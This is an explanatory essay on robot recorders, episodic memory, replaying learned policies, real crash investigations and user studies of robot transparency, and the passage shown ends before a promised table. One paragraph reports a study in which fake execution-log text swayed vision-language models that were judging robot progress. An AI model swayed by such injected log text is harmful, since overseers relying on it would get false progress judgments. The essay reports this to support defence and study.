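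*How to Use OpenEASE* (Bartels, Beetz and colleagues, 2015) describes two streams of data. The program that carries out the robot's plan logs each step, its goal and the robot's "beliefs", which are the program's current estimates of things like object locations. A separate database stores the much larger volume of sensor and motor data. Both streams carry timestamps, so someone who finds a step in the log can retrieve the matching sensor and motor data from the database.

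*KnowRob 2.0* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, 2018) describes a *narrative-enabled episodic memory*, which combines an "experience" with a "narrative". The experience is a time-indexed recording of positions, images and control signals. The narrative describes tasks, goals and effects in symbols that a program can search. When the robot cleared a table, for instance, the narrative linked a detection event to an object, and the object to a region of a particular camera image, so a reader can trace a word in the narrative to the pixels behind it. The *NEEM Handbook* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues) adds a "background" that lists the objects and agents present.

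*KnowRob 2.0* includes a sample query about how the robot picked up a cup, which body part it used and where it was standing. The system returns the left arm, a stored position, and start and end times about five seconds apart, and it can also draw the arm's path. Labels make such answers easy to read but don't guarantee that they are correct. For example, another sample query returns a grasp force of "50Nm", although newton-metres are a unit of torque.

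### Asking why the cup is there

Suppose the kitchen arm runs on a written plan and its owner asks, "Why did you put the cup there?" KnowRob takes queries in a logic language, so somebody has to translate the question first. The search could then go as follows, using invented entries.

| Part of the question | Where the answer comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which action moved the cup? | Narrative: latest successful putting-down action on an object of type "cup" | Action 12, from 14:05:02 to 14:05:07 |
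| What was the action for? | Narrative: the larger task containing action 12, and its logged goal | Clear the counter |
| Why that shelf? | The plan's entries for storage places, as they stood at 14:05:02 | Cups belong on shelf 2, which has free space |
| What did the arm detect there? | Experience: images and positions from those five seconds | A picture of shelf 2 with a gap on the left |

The owner could then get the answer "I was clearing the counter, cups belong on shelf 2, and there was room." The plan program used the goal and the storage entry to choose the shelf, so those entries are among the causes of the action, and the answer doesn't require a guess about the robot's motives.

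*Episodic Memories for Safety-Aware Robots* (Bartels, Beßler and Beetz, 2019) describes a robot that sorted surgical instruments using a kind of recipe, which divided a basket into slots, each for one type of instrument. The robot treated a slot as occupied if its memory contained a record of successfully putting an instrument there, and it used the same memory to decide where the next instrument should go. If someone had secretly emptied a slot, the robot would wrongly treat it as occupied, but its memory would still correctly explain why it chose a different slot.

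In the same experiment, the robot made 197 pick-and-place movements in 15 runs lasting 47 minutes, and logged 196 intrusions, in which a person came too close, and 226 contacts. A search across these events for contacts without a simultaneous intrusion found that they typically occurred when the gripper touched the table. Counting all 226 contacts as collisions with people would therefore overestimate the danger. Bartels and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds separating "light" from "severe" collisions were informed guesses. They demonstrated their queries on their own recordings and did not check the answers against an independent account of the events.

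The symbols also leave out information. KnowRob can represent a robot's position as the single most probable one, even though the underlying program holds probabilities for many positions. An investigator who reads only the narrative might not learn that the software rated two places almost equally likely. The memory can also cover activities that the robot observed, simulated or read about rather than performed, as *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (2023) explains, so an investigator has to filter those out.

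### Language models that read the logs

Few owners of a kitchen robot arm will write queries in a logic language. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture and its Implementation* (2022) describes an earlier system that let people ask a robot questions in ordinary language, such as "Where have you seen the red cup?" A neural network compared the question with compressed numerical versions of past episodes and generated a reply. A person can't read these compressed episodes to check the answer, as they could with KnowRob's symbols, and the network's weights may change as it stores new episodes.

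More recent systems let users ask a large language model about a robot's log, which remains readable. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) is a chat tool for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework through which a robot's software components exchange data. It uses log messages to answer questions about errors, and it looks for connections between odd sensor readings and failures. Such a tool could have many users, since an estimated 55% of commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package.

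How far an overseer should rely on such answers depends on the type of question. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested models on which components of a robot's software exchange which messages. Average accuracy was 98.22%, ranging from 95.33% for gpt-4.1 to 100% for gemini-2.5-pro, and most errors concerned the largest system. These questions cover how the software is connected, and an investigator could answer them all correctly without knowing why the cup fell.

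Scores on event logs are much lower, at least for ordinary computers. *LLMLogAnalyzer* (2025) tested several tools on 20,000 rows of Apache web-server logs and scored them with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

| Task | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | *LLMLogAnalyzer* with Llama-3-70B | *LLMLogAnalyzer* with Llama-3-8B |
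|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Filtering and searching | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Detecting anomalies | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Finding the root cause | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

An F1 of 0.45 does not mean that 45% of the answers were right. The models also date from 2024, so current ones may do considerably better. Still, the results are a reason to check a generated explanation of an accident against the original entries before relying on it. The steep fall in the last row also suggests that a small model running on the robot could be a poor substitute for a large one.

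A log can also mislead the model that reads it. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) tested vision-language models by showing them frames from robot recordings and asking whether progress on the task was rising or falling. It added text presented as an execution log, which either described the robot as advancing or regressing, or described only how the camera frames had been processed. The logs swayed the models' judgments. Some runs also included a warning that the log might be inaccurate. An overseer who wants an independent check on a robot's own messages should therefore have the model assess the frames before it sees any text.

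Another risk arises earlier, when software selects what to keep. *Learning to Live* (2026) presents RoboBeats, a memory pipeline designed to process a full day of robot video. One part selects changes worth describing, another writes a description with supporting images and timestamps, and a later step links records about the same people, objects and activities. The robot can then work out which bottle someone means by "my bottle" and where it last saw that bottle. This is a sensible design for a helpful robot, but an investigator may need different details. A grip loosening by two millimetres may not seem worth describing until the cup has fallen. If the memory is the only record, the investigator cannot recover what the software left out.

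### What changes with a learned policy

The arm's recorder still works with a learned policy. It can log the instruction, the pictures, the seven numbers of each command and the measured movement. The database is less useful for explaining why the robot acted, because those explanations depended on a plan program that recorded goals and storage places. The policy receives "put the cup on the shelf" and produces movements without recording that it chose shelf 2 or had detected a gap there, so a search for the reason would return only the owner's instruction.

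A partial remedy is to keep a written plan and use learning only for the movements within it. Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, in *Open Robotics Research*, describe a pizza-making robot that learned to roll dough by imitation. Its training divided the task into reaching, rolling and reaching back. Following a written plan, the robot fitted an ellipse to the dough and rolled along the ellipse's shorter axis to make the dough rounder. A log recorded which learned model the robot used, along with the path and forces. Investigators can therefore find out why the robot rolled in a certain direction, but the log would help less in explaining why the learned model pressed as hard as it did.

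People can also add the missing descriptions afterwards. The University of Bremen's *openease knowledge service laboratory* offers a tool for labelling recorded sequences with the action, the tools used and the outcome. Such labels would make a learned policy's logs searchable, but they record an observer's interpretation of what happened. The *NEEM Handbook* similarly notes that the intentions of people recorded in virtual reality are "not certainly known", because someone told to do one thing may start experimenting with another. A label such as "moved the cup to avoid the plate" could likewise be wrong about why a neural network moved the cup.

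The following illustrative figures, for an arm that makes ten decisions a second, help show whether the recorder could save everything inside the network. *Tokens* are the pieces of picture and instruction that the network processes.

| Data | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 7 numbers × 4 bytes × 10 per second | About 1 MB |
| Uncompressed video | 3 cameras × 640 × 480 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 per second | About 300 GB |
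| Activations | 32 layers × 4,096 values × 300 tokens × 2 bytes × 10 per second | About 2.8 TB |

The activations take up nearly three million times as much space as the commands, even though the calculation counts only one set of values per layer and ignores the intermediate ones. An arm that worked eight hours a day would produce almost 23 TB daily. Video compression might reduce the 300 GB of pictures to a few gigabytes, which would make them practical to keep. Storing every activation from every arm a company has sold is hardly practical, and most of the values would come from times when the arm didn't drop a cup.

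### Running the decision again

The alternative is to recompute the activations from the stored weights and inputs. If a policy also uses random noise, the recorder can save the *random seed*, a number from which the program generates that noise. If the network reduces each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, as OpenVLA does, storing three pictures per decision at ten decisions a second takes about 16 GB an hour without compression, and the seeds add less than a megabyte. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take 14 GB, but the company needs only one copy per version, not one per arm.

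After the cup falls, an engineer needs to recompute only the last few seconds. Ten seconds of movement involve 100 decisions and produce about 8 GB of activations, which is easy to handle. Replay in KnowRob, by contrast, shows the recorded data again without recomputing the decision. The draft standard lets manufacturers define their own fields, where they could store the additional data, namely the weights version and the seed. Its JPEG images are less suitable for this because compression alters pixel values, so the network would receive a slightly different image from the original.

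Even with the exact image, the second run may not match the first. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and a different chip, software library or number of simultaneous requests can change the order. The differences are usually tiny and leave the command unchanged. But if two movement codes have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. A model like OpenVLA predicts its seven codes one after another, so the later codes may change too.

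Discrepancies are larger if the engineer lacks the robot's memory or weights from that moment, or pairs a command with the wrong picture. A seed gives the same random values only if the program uses the same generator and calls it in the same order.

The commands take up only 1 MB an hour, so the recorder can keep all of them, and the engineer can detect such problems by comparing each recomputed command with the one the arm received. If all 100 agree, the recomputed activations are probably close to the originals, though not necessarily identical. If they first differ at the 43rd decision, the engineer knows to look there for a missing input or a near tie. A company could run this comparison before any accident to find out whether its logs are complete enough.

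When the commands match, the engineer can also run experiments that the original log could not support, such as removing a reflection from the picture taken just before the cup slipped and seeing whether the command changes. This works for only one decision at a time, because a changed command would move the arm differently and the next stored picture would no longer match the scene. To continue, the engineer needs a simulator or a real arm.

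## What investigators learned from machine records after accidents

An engineer who wants to replay a robot's decisions has to know which ones matter, which is often unclear after an accident. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) borrow three questions from aviation and healthcare: what happened, why it happened, and what people should change to prevent it from happening again. Safety investigators in those industries usually work separately from anyone trying to assign blame, so that witnesses will speak openly. People may learn from a log what happened but not why, even if they can get it, understand it and see it in time.

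### Staged accidents

Real robot accidents with good records are scarce, so the team behind the ethical black box staged some. In the first scenario from their project, RoboTIPS, an elderly resident lies injured on the floor while a care robot that should have called for help wanders around the flat. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes plans to recruit someone with no background in robotics as the neighbour, a health professional as the paramedic, and investigators from outside the project.

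The pilot in April 2022 was more modest. Winfield's blog describes five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory playing the resident, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. Only the man playing the resident knew the whole script. Two colleagues from Oxford inspected the scene, read the log of a humanoid robot called Pepper and interviewed everyone. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was "not always reliable". According to RoboTIPS, two specialists in accident investigation and robot safety also succeeded in the full version that July. In June 2023, another group found out why a girl's robot dog was misbehaving in a scenario involving a software virus. The project announced these successes without the log entries behind them, so its exoskeleton case is better evidence.

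In that case, staged in February 2024, volunteers played warehouse workers. "Paul" wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes, and "Mike" supervised him. They argued and scuffled, and Mike fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. He told the investigators that the suit had stopped responding and had kept him from shielding himself. The manager thought Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement.

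The exoskeleton's recorder took 12 readings every second. Six covered the electrical activity of Paul's arm muscles and the resulting decisions to move the suit's elbows, and the other six covered the position, torque and temperature of those elbows. A fault on the day kept the muscle readings out of the log.

When Paul fell, every value in the record dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that his suit had lost power. The organizers had in fact disconnected it, as planned. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but they also report a concern from the debriefing that a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The debriefing therefore recommended that the recorder regularly log a "heartbeat" to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators could still be fairly sure, since Paul's account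 of a rigid suit fitted a loss of power.

The investigators had low confidence about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but without the muscle readings they couldn't be certain. The recorder may also have missed a push, because one can last less than a second and fall between two readings.

The investigators also struggled to understand the data. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they asked for a tool that could plot values over time or play the log back as an animation. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked more pointed questions. But they also thought reading it first could be dangerous, because a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues similarly argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible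 social robots* that people shouldn't treat a robot's account of itself as neutral, and should weigh it with what witnesses and experts say.

Witnesses leave things out too. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) interviewed 22 people online, each of whom played the neighbour in the care-robot scenario. The participants looked at drawings, decided what to do and immediately afterwards described what they had seen and done. Even when the interviewer asked about the robot, several didn't mention that it had spoken or moved closer to them, details that a recorder can easily capture.

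Role-play is limited as evidence about real witnesses. Some participants may have tried to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only two said they would check whether the neighbour's door was unlocked, while several went to fetch their own robot first. Webb and colleagues also suspect that distractions at home may explain some of the missing details. A frightened neighbour might remember more or less than someone on a video call.

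The staged investigations have other weaknesses. Nobody investigated the same accident without the log, so the results can't show how much the recorder helped. The organizers also chose the causes, and a disconnected power supply is about the easiest fault for a recorder to reveal. The 2020 plan excluded project researchers from the investigating team, but Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written the project's earlier papers. Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, so its accident couldn't test whether investigators can explain a learned policy.

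### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained Uber's data for the whole trip.

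The log shows how the system interpreted the woman in the seconds before the crash. Radar detected her first, and the later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | System's label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
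| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman early enough, but it kept losing track of how she was moving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the label changed. It assumed that a newly labelled vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and treated an unknown object as stationary. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software restarted its prediction of her path each time it relabelled her.

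The published figures make it possible to estimate the latest time at which the car could have started braking and still stopped before hitting the woman. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under these limits, a car travelling at about 20 metres a second (45 mph) needs roughly 42 metres to stop. At that speed it covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the system would have had to start braking at least that long before impact. At that moment, it was predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

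Uber's system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to delay its response by one second. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, but it did not alert the operator. It then sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because its rules didn't allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

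The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police estimated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. The logged speeds imply that it was roughly 22 metres from the woman when the system recognized the emergency. In theory, immediate full braking could have narrowly prevented the collision. Even after a short delay, it would have made the impact much weaker than the actual one, which happened at 39 mph.

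Investigators could therefore use the records to explain much of why the crash happened, and Uber acted on what they found. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. It also left Volvo's own emergency braking on. That system had been off during the fatal trip because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's.

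But the log doesn't fully explain the labels. The table shows the label changing from vehicle to bicycle, for example, but not which features of the lidar data caused the change. The NTSB says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the system wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers. This is puzzling, because the NTSB also says the system could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, as long as it consistently labelled them a pedestrian. Investigators also couldn't tell whether the gentle slowdown had started before the operator grabbed the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact, because of a slight communication delay.

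The most useful explanations came from parts of the system that engineers had specified and could describe, such as the rule about earlier positions and the one-second delay. If Uber's car had run on a learned policy like the kitchen arm's, with no such rules or labels to log, investigators might have known its speed and steering at every moment but found nothing like the table above.

Investigators could still have tested a different software version on the same data, as Uber did after the crash. Uber fed the recorded sensor data to its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, about 88 metres away, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show which of them mattered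 most.

Uber's help was important throughout the NTSB investigation. The investigators worked in a group with representatives of Uber and Volvo, and Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data at their request. The investigators therefore had expert help that those in the exoskeleton case lacked, but it came from a company with a strong interest in the outcome.

### Who was watching the operator?

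A camera inside Uber's car filmed the operator throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes when the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up only about one second before it. The camera couldn't show what she was looking at because her phone was out of view, but her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

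The safety operator's longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash and about 23.5 minutes before it. Anyone watching the camera live would have had plenty of time to step in. The NTSB found that Uber could review such recordings afterwards but rarely did. The recording was available to the company and easy to understand, but it couldn't help prevent the crash because nobody was watching it.

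The NTSB regards long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the video from the front of the car, where the woman first appears about two seconds before the collision. A camera may record less than a person could have seen, so someone who saw only the video might conclude that the operator had too little time to react.

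After the crash, Uber put a second operator in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These changes address the timing problem directly, but they cost more than storing video that nobody watches, and companies hoping to save money on staff may not want them.

### What Cruise's regulators saw

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024).

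Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent concluded that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the crash as a side impact. The label helped explain the car's behaviour but was wrong about what had happened. An engineer who searched a fleet's logs for cars that had run over a pedestrian could therefore miss a case that the software had filed as a side impact.

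The video showed the event much more clearly. The full 45-second recording included the dragging, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Cruise said it had tried to send the whole recording to regulators, but only part of it arrived. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired to investigate the company's response, attributed this to "internet connectivity issues".

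California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One of the department's reasons, as Cruise later summarized it, was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to Luu's summary of the law firm's report, the department also said that the video Cruise played for it ended before the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel's investigation found that Cruise initially believed it had shown regulators the relevant part of the video, Fortune (2024) reported. The law firm nevertheless criticized Cruise's former managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also rejected the idea that a company can show officials a video and leave them to find the important facts. This seems right even when the connection works, because someone who watches a car hit a person may not realize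 that the car's slow movement afterwards is the part that needs explaining.

A bad connection can't explain Cruise's written report. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise would pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving a false record to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

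The recorder had worked, and the crucial scene was easy to understand. The problem was that the people who needed the information depended on Cruise to pass it on. The car's sensors could not show what Cruise's managers knew or intended, so finding that out took an investigation of the company.

### Crash data in Tesla's hands

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when private citizens seek a record. In 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was looking for a phone he had dropped.

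The car had stored detailed data about the crash, but Tesla said it couldn't find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer and found that the car had also sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The dispute was about access to the recording, which the car had made as intended. Most injured people couldn't have found or paid for a specialist to extract it. The recovered data could help the jury understand what the car had detected and what the driver had done. But the jury couldn't work out from any log how much responsibility belongs to a driver who stops watching the road and how much to a company whose system lets him, so it had to judge that for itself. It reached its decision six years after the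 crash, which is very late if other cars have the same fault.

Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Tesla had kept the descriptions in its reports on driverless taxis confidential. When they became public in 2026, they showed that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes.

With one column hidden in the published data, outsiders who knew only that a robotaxi had crashed would naturally have blamed the automated system, even if a person had been steering remotely. In such a crash, investigators should also ask about the remote operator's training, the connection delay and the camera view. An engineer who replayed the driving software's decisions could learn why it had needed help, but not why the operator then hit something.

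Tesla might reply that crash descriptions can reveal confidential information about its technology. This could justify removing particular technical details, but it is a weak reason for hiding whether a person or a computer was driving. A competitor learns little from this fact, and the public needs it to interpret the crash.

### A wrong answer to the right question

Remote staff can also cause mistakes without touching the controls. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, encountered a school bus and sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus's signals were active. Traffic must stop for these signals because children may be crossing. The assistant wrongly answered that they were not active.

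In some ways, this was what advocates of transparency want. The car detected the fact that mattered and, before acting, sent a plainly worded question to a person who had access to the situation and still had time to correct the car. But such a system depends on people answering correctly, and here the person gave the wrong answer.

A log kept only on the car would be a poor basis for investigating such a mistake. It would contain the question, the answer and perhaps the camera pictures, but the assistant may have seen something different. The connection could have delayed or blurred the image, or the signals could have been outside the displayed view. Or the picture may have been clear and the assistant careless or overworked. These explanations call for different remedies, such as a better connection, a different camera view or fewer cars per assistant. To choose between them, investigators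 need a recording of the assistant's screen and a record of how long the assistant took to answer.

The incident also makes it harder to judge whether Waymo has solved its problem with school buses. In December 2025, the company had announced a software recall because its cars had been passing stopped buses. Such a recall can be a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. If the cars pass fewer stopped buses after the update, it may have worked, or the cars may have met fewer of them, for instance during school holidays. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the cars encountered stopped buses, including the times they waited correctly.

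Waymo also needs to separate the software's mistakes from those of its remote staff. Suppose that its cars wrongly passed 20 of the 1,000 stopped buses they met before an update, and ten of the 1,000 they met afterwards (all invented figures). If remote staff gave the wrong answer in none of the earlier cases but eight of the later ones, the software's own mistakes fell from 20 to two, and the total only halved because of the new staff errors. Without separating the two, the company could waste a lot of time improving software that was no longer the main cause.

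Companies could let the car overrule a remote assistant when its own sensors suggest that a school bus's signals are on. This would probably have helped in Austin. But companies use remote assistance because the car is sometimes wrong or unsure, and a car that ignores correct advice may get stuck or do something dangerous. Waiting unnecessarily for a school bus is much less harmful than passing children who are crossing, so it seems sensible to require strong evidence before the car moves.

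### Accidents that nobody investigates

These cases became known because someone was hurt, a crash led to a lawsuit or regulators took an interest. Minor robot accidents are much harder to find. When Winfield and colleagues looked for statistics on robot accidents, a search of a US workplace safety database going back to 1984 returned only 43, all involving injuries and 29 of them fatal. They learned only from the national press that a security robot in a shopping mall had bruised a child's leg.

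The English National Health Service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year. Around 50,000 involve moderate or severe harm or death, and the other 97% or so concern less serious events, including some that harmed nobody. Airlines also investigate near misses, such as a technical failure that forces a pilot to abandon a take-off, so they can correct a poor maintenance procedure before it contributes to a fatal accident.

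An organization that looks only at collisions may miss faults in its software, as Uber's history illustrates. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, most often from behind. Those records probably contained few clues that the software discarded an object's past movements whenever it changed the object's label. But Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The labels may well have switched back and forth on many of those trips without consequence, because nobody was about to walk into the car's lane. An engineer searching for frequent label changes could have found the fault before a crash.

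Studying only accidents can also make a harmless event look dangerous. Suppose investigators find rapid label changes before nine out of ten crashes. If the labels also change rapidly in nine out of ten uneventful encounters with pedestrians, the changes alone don't help to predict a crash. Investigators would need to look for something else that distinguishes the two groups, such as whether the pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane. They can make this comparison only if the company keeps some logs from ordinary trips and lets them use those logs.

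The kitchen arm's manufacturer will likewise hear about the cup that cut someone's hand, and perhaps about an expensive vase. It is unlikely to hear about the twenty times the owner caught a slipping cup or swept up the pieces. If the arm's recorder keeps data only after a hard impact, there will be no record of the near misses. A better recorder would also save a few seconds of data whenever the grip slipped or the owner pressed the stop button, along with a random sample of successful grasps for comparison.

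## Experiments on people who are shown a robot's reasoning

A record of near misses is useful only if someone interprets it correctly. The investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident struggled to read their log, and the Waymo assistant in Austin gave a wrong answer to a plainly worded question. Researchers have studied such difficulties by showing part of a robot's reasoning to some people but not others and comparing the results.

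Suppose the kitchen arm has a small screen that shows "blue cup, shelf 2". Its owner *understands* the arm if she can say correctly what it is doing and why. She *trusts* it if she is willing to let it continue. She can *predict* it if she knows what it will do next, or how likely it is to succeed. She *detects an error* if she notices that the blue cup is dirty and belongs in the sink.

Improving one of these may not change the others, and can even make them worse. For instance, if the screen makes the owner trust the arm more, she may check the cups less often. Error detection matters most for oversight, because people can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed, but most of the experiments with robots measured something else.

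### Understanding what the robot is doing

Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson published an early experiment of this kind in 2017. People who knew nothing about a small mobile robot watched a live display of how it was selecting its actions, and they understood the robot better than those who saw only its behaviour. Programmers had written the robot's plan by hand, so the display only had to highlight the active step. A robot arm running *OpenVLA*'s model has no such steps, and researchers working with newer robots have had to find something else to display.

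Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, displayed the robot's guess about what a person wanted. Their 25 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick, while software tried to work out which object they were heading for and added its own movement towards it. The arm's movement was

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

where $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the software's, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the software becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the software has picked the bottle when the person wants the cup. The wrong movement then gets 70% of the weight, and the person finds the arm pulling away from the cup without knowing why.

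The participants put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling. In some trials, a tablet drew a box around the object the software guessed the person was aiming for, or a voice named it. In others, the tablet or voice also gave the software's confidence in the alternatives. All four displays increased the share of time that the software's guess matched the person's goal, and the guess changed less often. The effects were large. By a calculation from the published test statistics, which display people had, if any, accounted for about 25% of the variation in matching within participants when they shelved groceries and 47% when they sorted recycling. Adding the confidence values brought no measurable gain over identifying the target alone.

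The software could display a target because engineers had designed it to keep a list of candidate objects with a confidence value for each. The result is therefore better evidence of what users find helpful than of whether a learned policy can provide it.

For some robots, a language model writes the plan. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 turn requests such as setting a table into a sequence of actions for a two-armed robot. The researchers had defined the actions, such as "pick" and "pour", in advance. Thirty-five people each used three versions of the interface. One hid the plan and another listed its main steps. The full version also let people open each step, watch it separately in a simulation and change its details.

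Ratings of the robot's transparency averaged 4.34 with the hidden plan and 4.77 with the full version, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings for the list of main steps did not differ significantly from either. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with a plan as well as see it. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the full version also revealed details that the list left out. A non-significant result from 35 people is also weak evidence that the list had no effect.

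A transparency rating also does not measure how well people understand a robot. The questions came from a scale that *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) introduced for how transparent a robot's behaviour seems to people, which can differ from how explainable or predictable the robot is. In the experiment by Schroder and colleagues, no version helped people complete the tasks significantly better. Six participants reported that similar requests led to different plans. Sometimes the language model had reordered the steps in a way that left the arm in an awkward position, unable to reach its target, and people could read every step of such a plan without knowing why it failed.

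An explanation that gives the context of a robot's failure can help people choose a remedy. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied how to explain a robot's faults to people who have to help it recover. In an earlier version of this work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), non-experts saw a robot fail to pick up and place objects. Some explanations covered only the failed action, while others added its context. For the kitchen arm, the first kind might be "could not grasp the cup" and the second "could not grasp the cup because the kettle is in front of it" (invented wording). Explanations with context made people significantly better at choosing the right remedy than either the action-only explanations or the baseline did.

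Someone has to diagnose a fault before anyone can explain it, though, and a learned policy may provide only the failed movement. If a second program guessed the wrong cause, the owner would move the kettle and the arm would fail again.

### More trust in the same robot

Designers often hope that transparency will increase trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had people command several unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* compares three versions of the screen, which differed in how much of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty they showed.

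*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two related studies, which found that greater transparency could improve operators' performance and help them match their trust to the agent's reliability. Operators trusted the agent more when they saw more of its reasoning, but also displaying uncertainty did not raise their trust further. This may be a good sign, since an operator who learns that a plan could fail has a reason to check it.

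In these studies the agent advised people on plans, but *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used a robot that had learned a physical skill. It learned to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Some of the bottles had safety caps that need a push or a pinch, and a camera can't measure how hard someone is pushing. One part of the robot's software learned which orders of actions, such as grasp, push and twist, were likely to open a bottle. Another part, a neural network, predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

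The researchers divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone watched a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. Four groups also saw an explanation. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next actions, choosing from eight options.

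The table gives each group's advantage over people who saw only the videos, in standard deviations. These figures follow from the published test statistics.

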